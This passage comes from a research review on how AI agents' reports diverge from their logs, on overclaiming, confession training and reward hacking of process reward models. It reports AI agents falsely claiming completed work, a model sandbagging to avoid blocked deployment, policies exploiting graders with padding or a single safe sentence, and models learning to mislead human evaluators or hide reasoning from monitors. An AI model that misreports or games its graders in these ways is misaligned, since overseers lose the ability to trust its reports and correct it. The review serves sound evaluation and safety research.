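Agents often depart from their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether their reports then describe the plan instead of the work. They reduced each record to a sequence of action types and measured divergence between the plan $P$ and the log $L$ as

$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}.$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both records in the same order, allowing gaps. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads it and runs the tests, the LCS is 2 and the divergence is 1/3. The average divergence was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan.

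A second measure, the repair index, compares the report $R$ with both other records:

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

If the agent in the example reports reading, editing and testing, the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because the report matches the plan completely and the log only in part. Over 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that diverged most, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

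Some of that correlation comes from the definitions. The index can be positive only in sessions where the log diverges from the plan, because when every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that controlling for the lengths of the three records hardly changed the result, but this does not remove the built-in link. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much correlation arises without any drift.

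### A checker that believed the agent

Reports can make false claims as well as leave things out. The model that matched claims to actions also checked each claim against the log and classified 35.3% as unsupported. To test the model's accuracy, a human coder judged 99 of the claims it had checked, using the same logs but without seeing its verdicts.

| Human verdict | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported |
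|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

Of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported, the checker accepted 37. The two agreed on 56% of claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. The human count cannot replace the checker's, because the researchers sampled only claims the rules could not settle and balanced the sample across the checker's verdicts. The omission result still holds, since a checker that accepts too many claims would understate omission.

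In one unsupported case, the agent reported "All tests pass" after running commands that only searched the test files. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log showed only that it had inspected an automated build-and-test run and read configuration files for such runs. The checker made errors even though it could compare each claim with the session's actions. This matters for labelling because a judge given the log may still accept claims that the log does not support.

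### Counting false claims against the log

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by asking a narrower question. They told agents to review a set of files, and a program checked whether at least one distinctive line from each file had reached the agent. A judge model then received the agent's report and a list of the unread files. The judge only had to interpret the report's claims, because the program had already established which files the agent opened.

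Agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed its review was complete in 409 of these runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted the gap in 152. The report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of the 774 runs. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. In a separate experiment with six models, agents opened more files when they were required to delegate work to subagents, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

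These rates come from five demanding tasks, and everyday rates could be much lower. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. However, they counted a file as read after a single line, which understates how much work agents skipped.

False reports are also common in customer service tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 1,730 failed runs on τ²-Bench, where a program checks the final state of a database. The agent's closing message claimed success in 616 of them, and admitted failure or handed the case over in 753. The other messages were unclear. The paper classified the messages by word patterns, and these labels agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

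Agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on the airline tasks and 47% on the retail tasks, but only 3% on the telecom tasks, where a simulated user can also check the state. Language models that judged the runs rated them as more complete when the agent confidently said it had finished, whatever the real outcome. According to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), changing only a web agent's narration can make judges accept more failed runs.

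### When success lies outside the run

An agent can report its actions accurately and still be wrong about what they achieved. If it rewrites a web page and claims that more people will sign up, the log can show the rewrite but not whether sign-ups will increase. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this case by keeping the agent fixed and varying what its evaluator could see.

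In each cycle, the agent made one change to a sign-up website. A simulator that the agent could not access then calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. It used four features of the site: a clear button or link inviting people to sign up, the page size, the number of sign-up steps, and the length of the text. An evaluator then accepted the change or restored the previous version.

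One evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why. Another, a stronger model, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included an instruction to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The outside evaluator accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator judged changes in three series of six cycles.

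| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Sign-ups: best accepted version → final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 10 (56%) | 95.0 → 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 100.0 → 86.7 |
| Outside evaluator | 8 | 0, by definition | 113.0 → 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought none. The strong judge was better than the agent's own report, but four of the nine changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected three of the eight changes that raised them. It once accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become larger.

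Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success could be checked in the files. The site had to contain a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge had these requirements and made no errors. The agent's report was still unreliable, and half of the changes accepted based on that report brought no improvement.

This preliminary draft reports a small study, with one agent model and three repetitions of each condition. One different verdict by the judge would move its 44% by four to seven points. The outside evaluator's zero is uninformative because that evaluator checks the same sign-up count that defines an error. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. The original counted only changes that left sign-ups the same, and under it all three evaluators would have scored zero on the first task, because every bad change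 they accepted lowered sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible, but it departs from their registered plan, which they disclosed as an amendment.

They conclude that the evaluator's access to the world matters more than its quality. The two tasks only partly support this, because they differ in more than one way. On the sign-up task, the judge could read or calculate all four features from the files but did not know how strongly each affected sign-ups. On the second task, it knew exactly what counted. Giving the judge the simulator's formula on the first task would show whether it needed access to the result or only knowledge of the rule.

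An outside measure can also reward the wrong thing. The simulator credited removing an email verification step with seven extra sign-ups. The judge had rejected that change on the reasonable grounds that it would inflate the number of unverified accounts, but Park and Choi count the rejection as one of the judge's mistakes.

### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced an answer or action. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that reasoning can give reasons that played no part in that process or leave out reasons that did. Faithfulness is separate from truth. If the agent in the appointment run misread its own command, its report "Moved to 14 May" would accurately reflect its thinking but still be false.

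A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether models that use the hint acknowledge it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 open reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of their private thinking texts but only 28.6% of their visible answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts. Acknowledgment can also depend on what the hint encourages. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

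Another test changes an agent's reasoning and checks whether its action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the experimenters inserted the reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The larger Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs with the same insertion. In these tests, the reasoning influenced the action even when the history contradicted it.

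*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found that editing an agent's reasoning in a grid world strongly redirected its preferred action. But the preference usually settled well before the reasoning ended, so the last part may have had little effect. This fits earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). In that work, reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but a model that has already settled on an answer may keep writing.

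For step labels, it therefore matters when the agent wrote the text. Text written before an action can help cause it, so a PRM that scores this text can change what the agent does, while a report written afterwards cannot have caused the action. In both cases, whether the step was correct is a separate question, as the locked file example shows.

### Rewarding honesty separately

If agents misreport because a good report earns reward, developers could reward honesty instead. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers and then, when asked, writes a separate confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. In RePro,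 by contrast, the agent's assessment of its run changes the reward for that run.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

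The confession judge can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually easier than fooling the judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward. But after tricking them, the model can show the judge exactly how it did so. If the judge accepts that confession 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

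One experiment supports this argument. The task set a word count for each sentence, and a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write the required count, such as "(12)", after a sentence even when the sentence had a different length. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. Word counts are a favourable case, because a violation is easy to verify once someone points it out.

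The argument is weaker for misbehaviour that is hard to detect and hard to explain. If the judge misses an offence 98% of the time and misunderstands an honest account of it 10% of the time, leaving it out earns the model more reward. Developers could build tasks with known loopholes and penalize any confession that omits them, but the model would still have to be as honest about loopholes nobody anticipated.

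Training also affected some kinds of honesty more than others. After training, the model's confessions more often identified its misbehaviour as a failure to follow an objective. On a test of deliberate underperformance, they did so less often. The model often admitted giving wrong answers on that test but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would block its deployment. Barak and colleagues class most of these cases as borderline.

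Confessions also miss errors the model does not know about. OpenAI found that most unconfessed violations came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it set a date to 14 May will not report the error. Models can also confess to faults they do not have. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model gave a specific, sinister-sounding account of its goals that matched nothing the researchers had trained into it.

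Training models to be honest in their main answers has had limited success so far. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Those tests included no separate request for a confession, so they don't show whether one would have revealed the unread files.

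### What narration can add to a step label

Narration is most useful as evidence of what the agent was trying to do. In the appointment run, the task and the log are enough to label step 2 wrong. But the agent reported "Moved to 14 May", which was the right date, even though its command used the wrong one. This suggests that it made a slip in carrying out the task rather than misunderstanding it, and a developer would fix those two problems differently.

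Labellers can also use an agent's claims to decide what to check. If an agent reports that "all tests pass", the labeller should look for the test command and its result in the log and base the label on those. If the result isn't in the log, as with future sign-ups, the labeller needs another source, such as a judge that can query the environment. Because reports leave out most actions, labellers should infer little from an omission.

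Admissions of failure deserve more weight than claims of success, since agents usually gain nothing by inventing them. But if admissions are used to lower step labels, an agent that admits to an error, such as using the wrong date, will lose reward, and training will favour agents that keep quiet. Confessions work because the reward for confessing is separate from the reward for the task, and this use would end that separation. The same problem arises if an admission only prompts someone to check the log, because the agent still loses reward it would have kept by staying silent.

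It is safer to use agents' admissions to find faults in the grader. If several agents admit that they passed by writing "14 May" in the email without setting that date in the calendar, the developer can make the grader check the calendar in every run. Agents that did this then lose the same reward whether or not they admitted it.

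## What a model learns when it is trained on a process reward model's scores

A grader's weaknesses matter more once a model trains against it, because training reinforces whatever scores highest. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with a PRM as the grader. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math contest for strong high-school students. They tracked whether the final answers were right, but the only reward was the PRM's score.

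| PRM providing the reward | Reward during training | Accuracy on the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

The model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions when trained on the Skywork PRM's scores, and to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" when trained on the Qwen PRM's scores.

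### Rewarding the last step or the lowest

A PRM gives a score to every step, so a developer has to combine the scores into one reward. The Skywork PRM estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest score. For a solution with step scores $r_1,\ldots,r_n$, the two rewards are

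$$R_{\text{last}} = r_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{lowest}} = \min(r_1,\ldots,r_n).$$

The next table applies both rules to three attempts at a hard problem. All the scores are invented.

| Attempt | Estimated chance of success after each step | Last | Estimated chance that each step is right | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain solution with a mistake in step 2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
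| Elaborate solution with the same mistake | 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | **1.0** |

When the lowest score is the reward, writing more can never help. Each score depends only on the text up to that step, so a new step leaves the earlier scores as they were and can only lower the minimum:

$$\min(r_1,\ldots,r_n,r_{n+1}) \le \min(r_1,\ldots,r_n).$$

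The highest-scoring policy is therefore to write one safe step and stop. Once every attempt in a group consists of the same sentence, GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, so the model keeps writing that sentence. The trick also works on every problem, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that reward hacking tends to grow when the same exploit works on many prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

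The Qwen PRM scored the opening sentence correctly, since the sentence contains no error. The mistake was treating "no wrong steps" as the whole goal. *Wrong the Same Way* describes a different weakness in language-model judges, which sometimes accept a generic opening as a correct answer. Giving zero to any solution without a final answer would stop the model from exploiting the PRM in this way, though it might then find another exploit.

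When the last score is the reward, an empty opening on its own receives little reward, because an accurate forecast at that point would equal the model's small chance of solving the problem. Earlier mistakes reduce the reward only if they lower the final score. By the last step the solution is complete, so the score should reflect whether the answer is right. A score above 0.8 for solutions that are almost always wrong is therefore a false acceptance.

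### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the Skywork PRM's scores depended on the mathematics or the wording. They reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Solutions | Average score from the Skywork PRM |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

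Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that 43% of the gain was style:

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 0.43.$$

The test would be stronger if it also included reworded solutions from the untrained model as a control, because rewording might lower any score a little. This probably explains little of the drop, since rewording ordinary solutions in a separate test lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average.

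Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% of the gain the content component, but accuracy hardly moved during training, so most of it was probably wrong mathematics that the PRM accepted rather than better reasoning. Some of it could also be style that rewording left in place, such as the length of the solution or its division into steps. The share of the gain that came from reward hacking was therefore probably much larger than the 43% that depended on wording.

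### Whether PRMs only detect fluency

The paper's measurements only partly support its broader claim that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Tiwari and colleagues altered solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and recorded the average change in score. Four alterations kept the meaning, and the other four should have lowered the score.

| Alteration | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
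|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen PRM evidently compares the solution with the question. Its score fell by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the numbers in the question changed but the solution did not, whereas a PRM that detected only fluency would have given the same score. The Qwen PRM also responded strongly to invented assumptions, such as a sudden claim that two quantities are both greater than 20.

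An unrelated question lowered the Qwen PRM's score far less than changed numbers did, so it seems better at detecting a contradiction than at detecting that a solution answers a different question. The paper's text describes the Skywork PRM as the one that reliably penalizes unrelated questions, with a typical drop of about 0.8, but the paper's averages show a larger drop for the Qwen PRM.

The term "fluency detector" fits the Skywork PRM better, because an invented assumption lowered its scores so little. But this evidence is indirect, since these tests used the 7-billion-parameter version and the training run used the smaller one. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for added text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and found the small Skywork PRM far easier to fool than either of the larger PRMs.

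The training result also depends on how hard the problems were. The two 2024 AIME exams have 30 problems in total, so an accuracy of 3% is about one problem. A model this weak rarely writes a correct solution, so even a perfect reward would have had little to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a comparison model on correct answers, and they do not report repeated runs. Their experiment shows that a PRM's score can rise almost to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, but it leaves open what happens when a model can solve a fair share of its problems.

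### Padding, order and confident words

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested more PRMs by changing solutions in ways that should not matter. They added steps that repeated earlier ones, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, and added words such as "clearly". About half of the 4,687 solutions contained an error that a language model had inserted. For each PRM, they measured how much each change reduced the correlation between its scores and the correctness of the answers.

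| Model | Correlation before | Drop: padding | Drop: reordering | Drop: confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | **0.152** | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | **0.089** | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | **0.115** | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | **0.093** | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B as judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | **0.014** | 0.006 |

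Confident wording barely affected the scores, which is further evidence against the idea that PRMs mainly reward assured prose. Structure mattered more, and the PRMs had different weaknesses. Among the useful scorers, the untrained judge's scores changed least, although they tracked correctness slightly less well to begin with.

Padding can raise a reward when a developer averages the step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and $m$ added steps average $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the average changes by

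$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}}-\bar r\right).$$

When the reward is the average of the step scores, a model can raise it by restating something true, which is an easy way to write a high-scoring step. For example, adding three restatements that score 0.9 to five steps that average 0.6 raises the average by 3/8 × 0.3, or about 0.11. Extra steps can never raise the lowest score, but using the lowest score as the reward encourages the model to write too little. A developer who switches from the lowest score to the average therefore starts rewarding the model for writing too much instead.

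Padding raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. This threshold is relative, so even a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts, and the effect may be less serious than it sounds. With Math-Shepherd, 22.4% of the scores rose by more than 10%, but the average score fell slightly.

Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as random noise. If noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ is unrelated to correctness or to the original scores, which have variance $\sigma_S^2$, the correlation shrinks by a factor of

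$$\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_\eta^2}}.$$

In the plot of the scores, flawed solutions moved up while correct ones mostly stayed where they were. Noise would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores to produce Math-Shepherd's drop, but the noise formula does not apply because the change was related to correctness. Such a change is worse for training than noise would be, because a policy could raise the scores of its wrong solutions by changing their order.

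Some of the reordered solutions may have deserved a different score. Human annotators checked 500 altered solutions and found that reordering had broken 11.3% of the solutions it was applied to. Shihab and colleagues removed the broken solutions they identified, but a check of 500 cannot have found them all.

They also tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. Penalizing length helped against padding but not reordering. Flagging unusually high scores caught almost none of the altered solutions, because their scores were within the normal range. The most balanced defence took the lower of the process reward model's score and a judge's, but its AUROC was only 0.72. They did not train a policy, so the study shows which changes a policy could exploit but not which ones it would find.

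### A PRM trained without labels

Training on a PRM's scores can work when the problems are not too hard for the model. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the harder problems in MATH and compared several rewards. One came from a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and another came from uPRM, a PRM trained on the same solutions without any labels.

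uPRM learns from a language model's probabilities. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step, then check how likely the model finds those signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j)=\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

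Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model's probabilities for a plus sign at those steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Placing the first error at step 2 gives a log probability of log 0.9 + log 0.7, or −0.46. Placing it at step 1 gives −2.30, placing it at step 3 gives −2.23, and assuming no error gives −1.82, so step 2 is the most plausible place for the first error.

The method scores several solutions in one prompt, so solutions already marked serve as examples for later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains uPRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. Giving every solution the same label could produce a very high joint score, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to correct for this shortcut.

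The two PRMs were practically equal at choosing among eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.1% for uPRM and 60.0% for the one with human labels. But they behaved very differently as rewards. The table gives the average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results. An asterisk means at least one run ended in reward hacking, so the researchers tested the last version saved before the hacking began.

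| Model trained | Final answers only | PRM with human labels | The same PRM, plus final answers for 10% of the data | uPRM | uPRM, plus final answers for 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 46.5* | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Hacked too soon to test | Hacked too soon to test | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Hacked too soon to test | 47.2* | 48.6* | 48.2* |

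The smallest model did better with either PRM than with final answers alone, so a model can learn something useful from a PRM's score before it learns to exploit it. The asterisked figures are optimistic, though, because a developer has to notice the hacking to know which version to keep. Gadetsky and colleagues used a reward close to the lowest step score and training did not collapse, so that rule does not always lead to collapse within a training run, even though a single safe sentence would still score well.

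uPRM delayed hacking but did not prevent it in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Gadetsky and colleagues do not know why it held up better, and say so. Their result is a good reason to test PRMs by training on them, since choosing among finished answers had shown no difference.

### Adding the final answer to the reward

One way to counter reward hacking is to check the final answer as well as the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the problem as adding step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of outcome rewards. But rewards based only on final answers can soon stop distinguishing between attempts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trained models to explain decisions under written policies, outcome-only rewards reached their maximum within a few training steps, leaving little to learn from.

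Adding a few final answers does not reliably make a weak PRM safe. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, known answers for 10% of the data did not prevent hacking of the PRM trained on human labels, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found that 1% was enough to prevent a collapse. The two studies used different scorers and training methods, so neither figure is a safe general rule. A gate that gives no reward to any solution with a wrong answer would have prevented both results in *Reward Under Attack*, but it would also have left that small model with almost no reward.

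*ScalePRM* (2025) tests a second signal that needs no known answers, giving a weight of 0.8 to a PRM's verdict on the whole solution and 0.2 to the step scores. Both come from the same kind of PRM, so both may miss the same error. The paper also trains with known answers for comparison.

A more accurate grader reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using language models to grade each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker grader agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of the criteria, and the stronger one on 92%. In one comparison, the model trained with the weaker grader improved and then got worse, while the one trained with the stronger grader improved until the end of training. The stronger grader still gave credit that the panel rejected.

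### Training a PRM against an opponent

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, try to remove a PRM's weaknesses before anyone uses it. In their method, APRM, a generator model rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and the PRM judges whether the new step is correct. The generator receives +1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still right. The PRM receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors to receive a reward.

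The generator and the PRM take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from present and past versions of the generator. Including past versions is meant to help the PRM keep detecting the kinds of errors they produced. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing features such as its numbers and order of operations with those of a reference solution. This avoids human labels, but the program could count a valid step as wrong if it uses a different method from the reference.

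Juneja and colleagues also prove that their game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. They do not claim that training finds it. Even at equilibrium, the PRM could still be inaccurate, though it could not do better against that generator.

The APRM paper reports that APRM raised the accuracy of the models it guided by an average of 3.4 points over the best earlier PRM. Some of the paper's averages do not match the scores beside them. Simple averages of those scores put APRM between 1.8 and 2.9 points ahead of a PRM trained with tree search, depending on the model it guided. The tests used APRM to guide a search for solutions, so they do not show whether a policy trained on its scores would learn to exploit it. The generator is trained only to change single steps, but a policy can also exploit a PRM by leaving things out.

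### When the evaluators are people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward stands in for human approval, can teach models to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers are right.

For comparison, the researchers trained the model with a perfect outcome reward, which it earned only for correct answers in question answering and only for code that passed every test in programming. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reward reduced the incentive to mislead but did not make the answers easier to check. In question answering, the model had no reason to improve its explanations, which often failed to convince, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

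Kirchner and colleagues tackled that problem in 2024 by rewarding solutions that a weaker model could check, an approach known as a prover-verifier game. The stronger model, the prover, tries in one role to write correct solutions that the weaker model, the verifier, will accept, and in another to write wrong ones that the verifier will also accept. The verifier learns from both. This method resembles APRM, but it also aims to change how the prover writes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that the verifiers in such games learn from known correct labels, so they still need a trustworthy source of answers.

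*Honesty Is a Race* also reports that, in its experiments, models that were better at producing certificates (evidence a program can check) bluffed less. This makes sense if honest evidence and bluffing are alternative ways to earn the same reward, because a model that can produce the evidence gains less from bluffing.

### From mathematics to agents

The PRM training experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Gadetsky and colleagues used only mathematics. The closest result for agents is Choudhury's on ALFWorld, where the success rate fell by 12 points while the PRM's scores kept rising. This is the same kind of divergence, but the drop was far smaller than a collapse to zero. The result comes from one simulated environment, so it doesn't establish how severe the problem is for agents in general.

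Unlike mathematics models, agents issue commands that have to work, and a PRM can compare what they write with the environment's responses. This could help, but only if the PRM relies on those responses. In the appointment run, a PRM that scores the last step from the agent's narration alone could give full marks to "Done. The appointment is on 14 May", even if the calendar shows a different date.

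Scoring by the lowest step would also work poorly for agents. If the PRM scores only the steps taken, an agent that opens the calendar and then gives up scores higher than one that tries the whole task and makes one mistake, because stopping isn't scored. Averaging the step scores would instead reward an agent for rereading the calendar several times. A PRM for agents should be sensitive to the order of steps, because sending the email before setting the date can have real consequences.

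Relying on final answers is probably a weaker defence for agents. Comparing a number with an answer key seldom goes wrong, but mixing in results from a poor grader, such as the email grader, would reinforce the errors that the step scores were meant to catch.

### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

Developers also read an agent's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and a reward that depends on that reasoning could make it less reliable as evidence. If a grader penalizes thoughts about cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing the thought down. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one guideline, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that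 models do not learn to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's own training had not always met this standard. In some cases, graders had seen the reasoning of recent models. OpenAI's analysis of these cases argues that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. Accidental exposure is a weaker test than deliberately rewarding the reasoning at every step, as many PRMs do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company tests during training and before deployment how well monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

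The guideline conflicts with methods such as Choudhury's and Liu and colleagues', which score an agent's written reasoning as well as its commands at each step. A developer could instead give the PRM only the task, the commands and the environment's responses. In the appointment run, writing "Moved to 14 May" in the reasoning would no longer affect the score. The PRM would have less information about what the agent was trying to do, but a developer could still read the reasoning outside training.

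Training can still change the reasoning when it is hidden from the grader, because GRPO reinforces all the text in a well-rewarded run, including the reasoning. But two runs with the same actions get the same reward whatever their reasoning says, so the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look better. There is less room to hide reasoning in mathematics. When the written solution is what a PRM has to check, hiding it would leave only the final answer to score.

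## What human reviewers find in graders and agent runs

Final results can correct a PRM's scores only if the grader judges those results correctly. People can test a grader by comparing its verdicts with the records of finished runs. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, using a benchmark of 165 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, software-development and map sites. In four sets of runs by GPT-5.5, the automatic grader rejected 468 runs. The reviewers concluded that 47 of those, or 10%, had completed the task.

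### Correct runs that the grader rejected

The four settings differed in how many actions the agent could take and whether it received written instructions for navigating the sites. In all four, the agent wrote down after each action what the action had achieved, how far along the task was, and what to do next.

| Setting | Successes according to the grader | Successes after review | Wrongly rejected |
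|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 actions, with instructions | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 actions, with instructions | 51 | 63 | 12 |

Reviewers overturned a rejection only if the record showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They looked first at the state of the site, then at screenshots from before and after each action, the result of each command, and the agent's final answer. They read the agent's notes last and never let them override the other evidence. A half-completed form still counted as a failure, as did an answer that wasn't supported by any page the agent had visited.

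Most of the errors came from strict matching. The grader rejected correct answers for extra words, an unexpected format, or a different order when the task had not specified one. It also missed some changes the agent had made. In one run, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step. It then issued several badly formatted commands, and the system recorded even its correct exit as an error.

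These errors can distort comparisons between agents as well as lower their scores. Without instructions, the agent seemed to have six fewer successes with the larger budget than with the smaller one, but after review the difference was only one. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two budgets directly, but the grader clearly made more mistakes with one budget than with the other.

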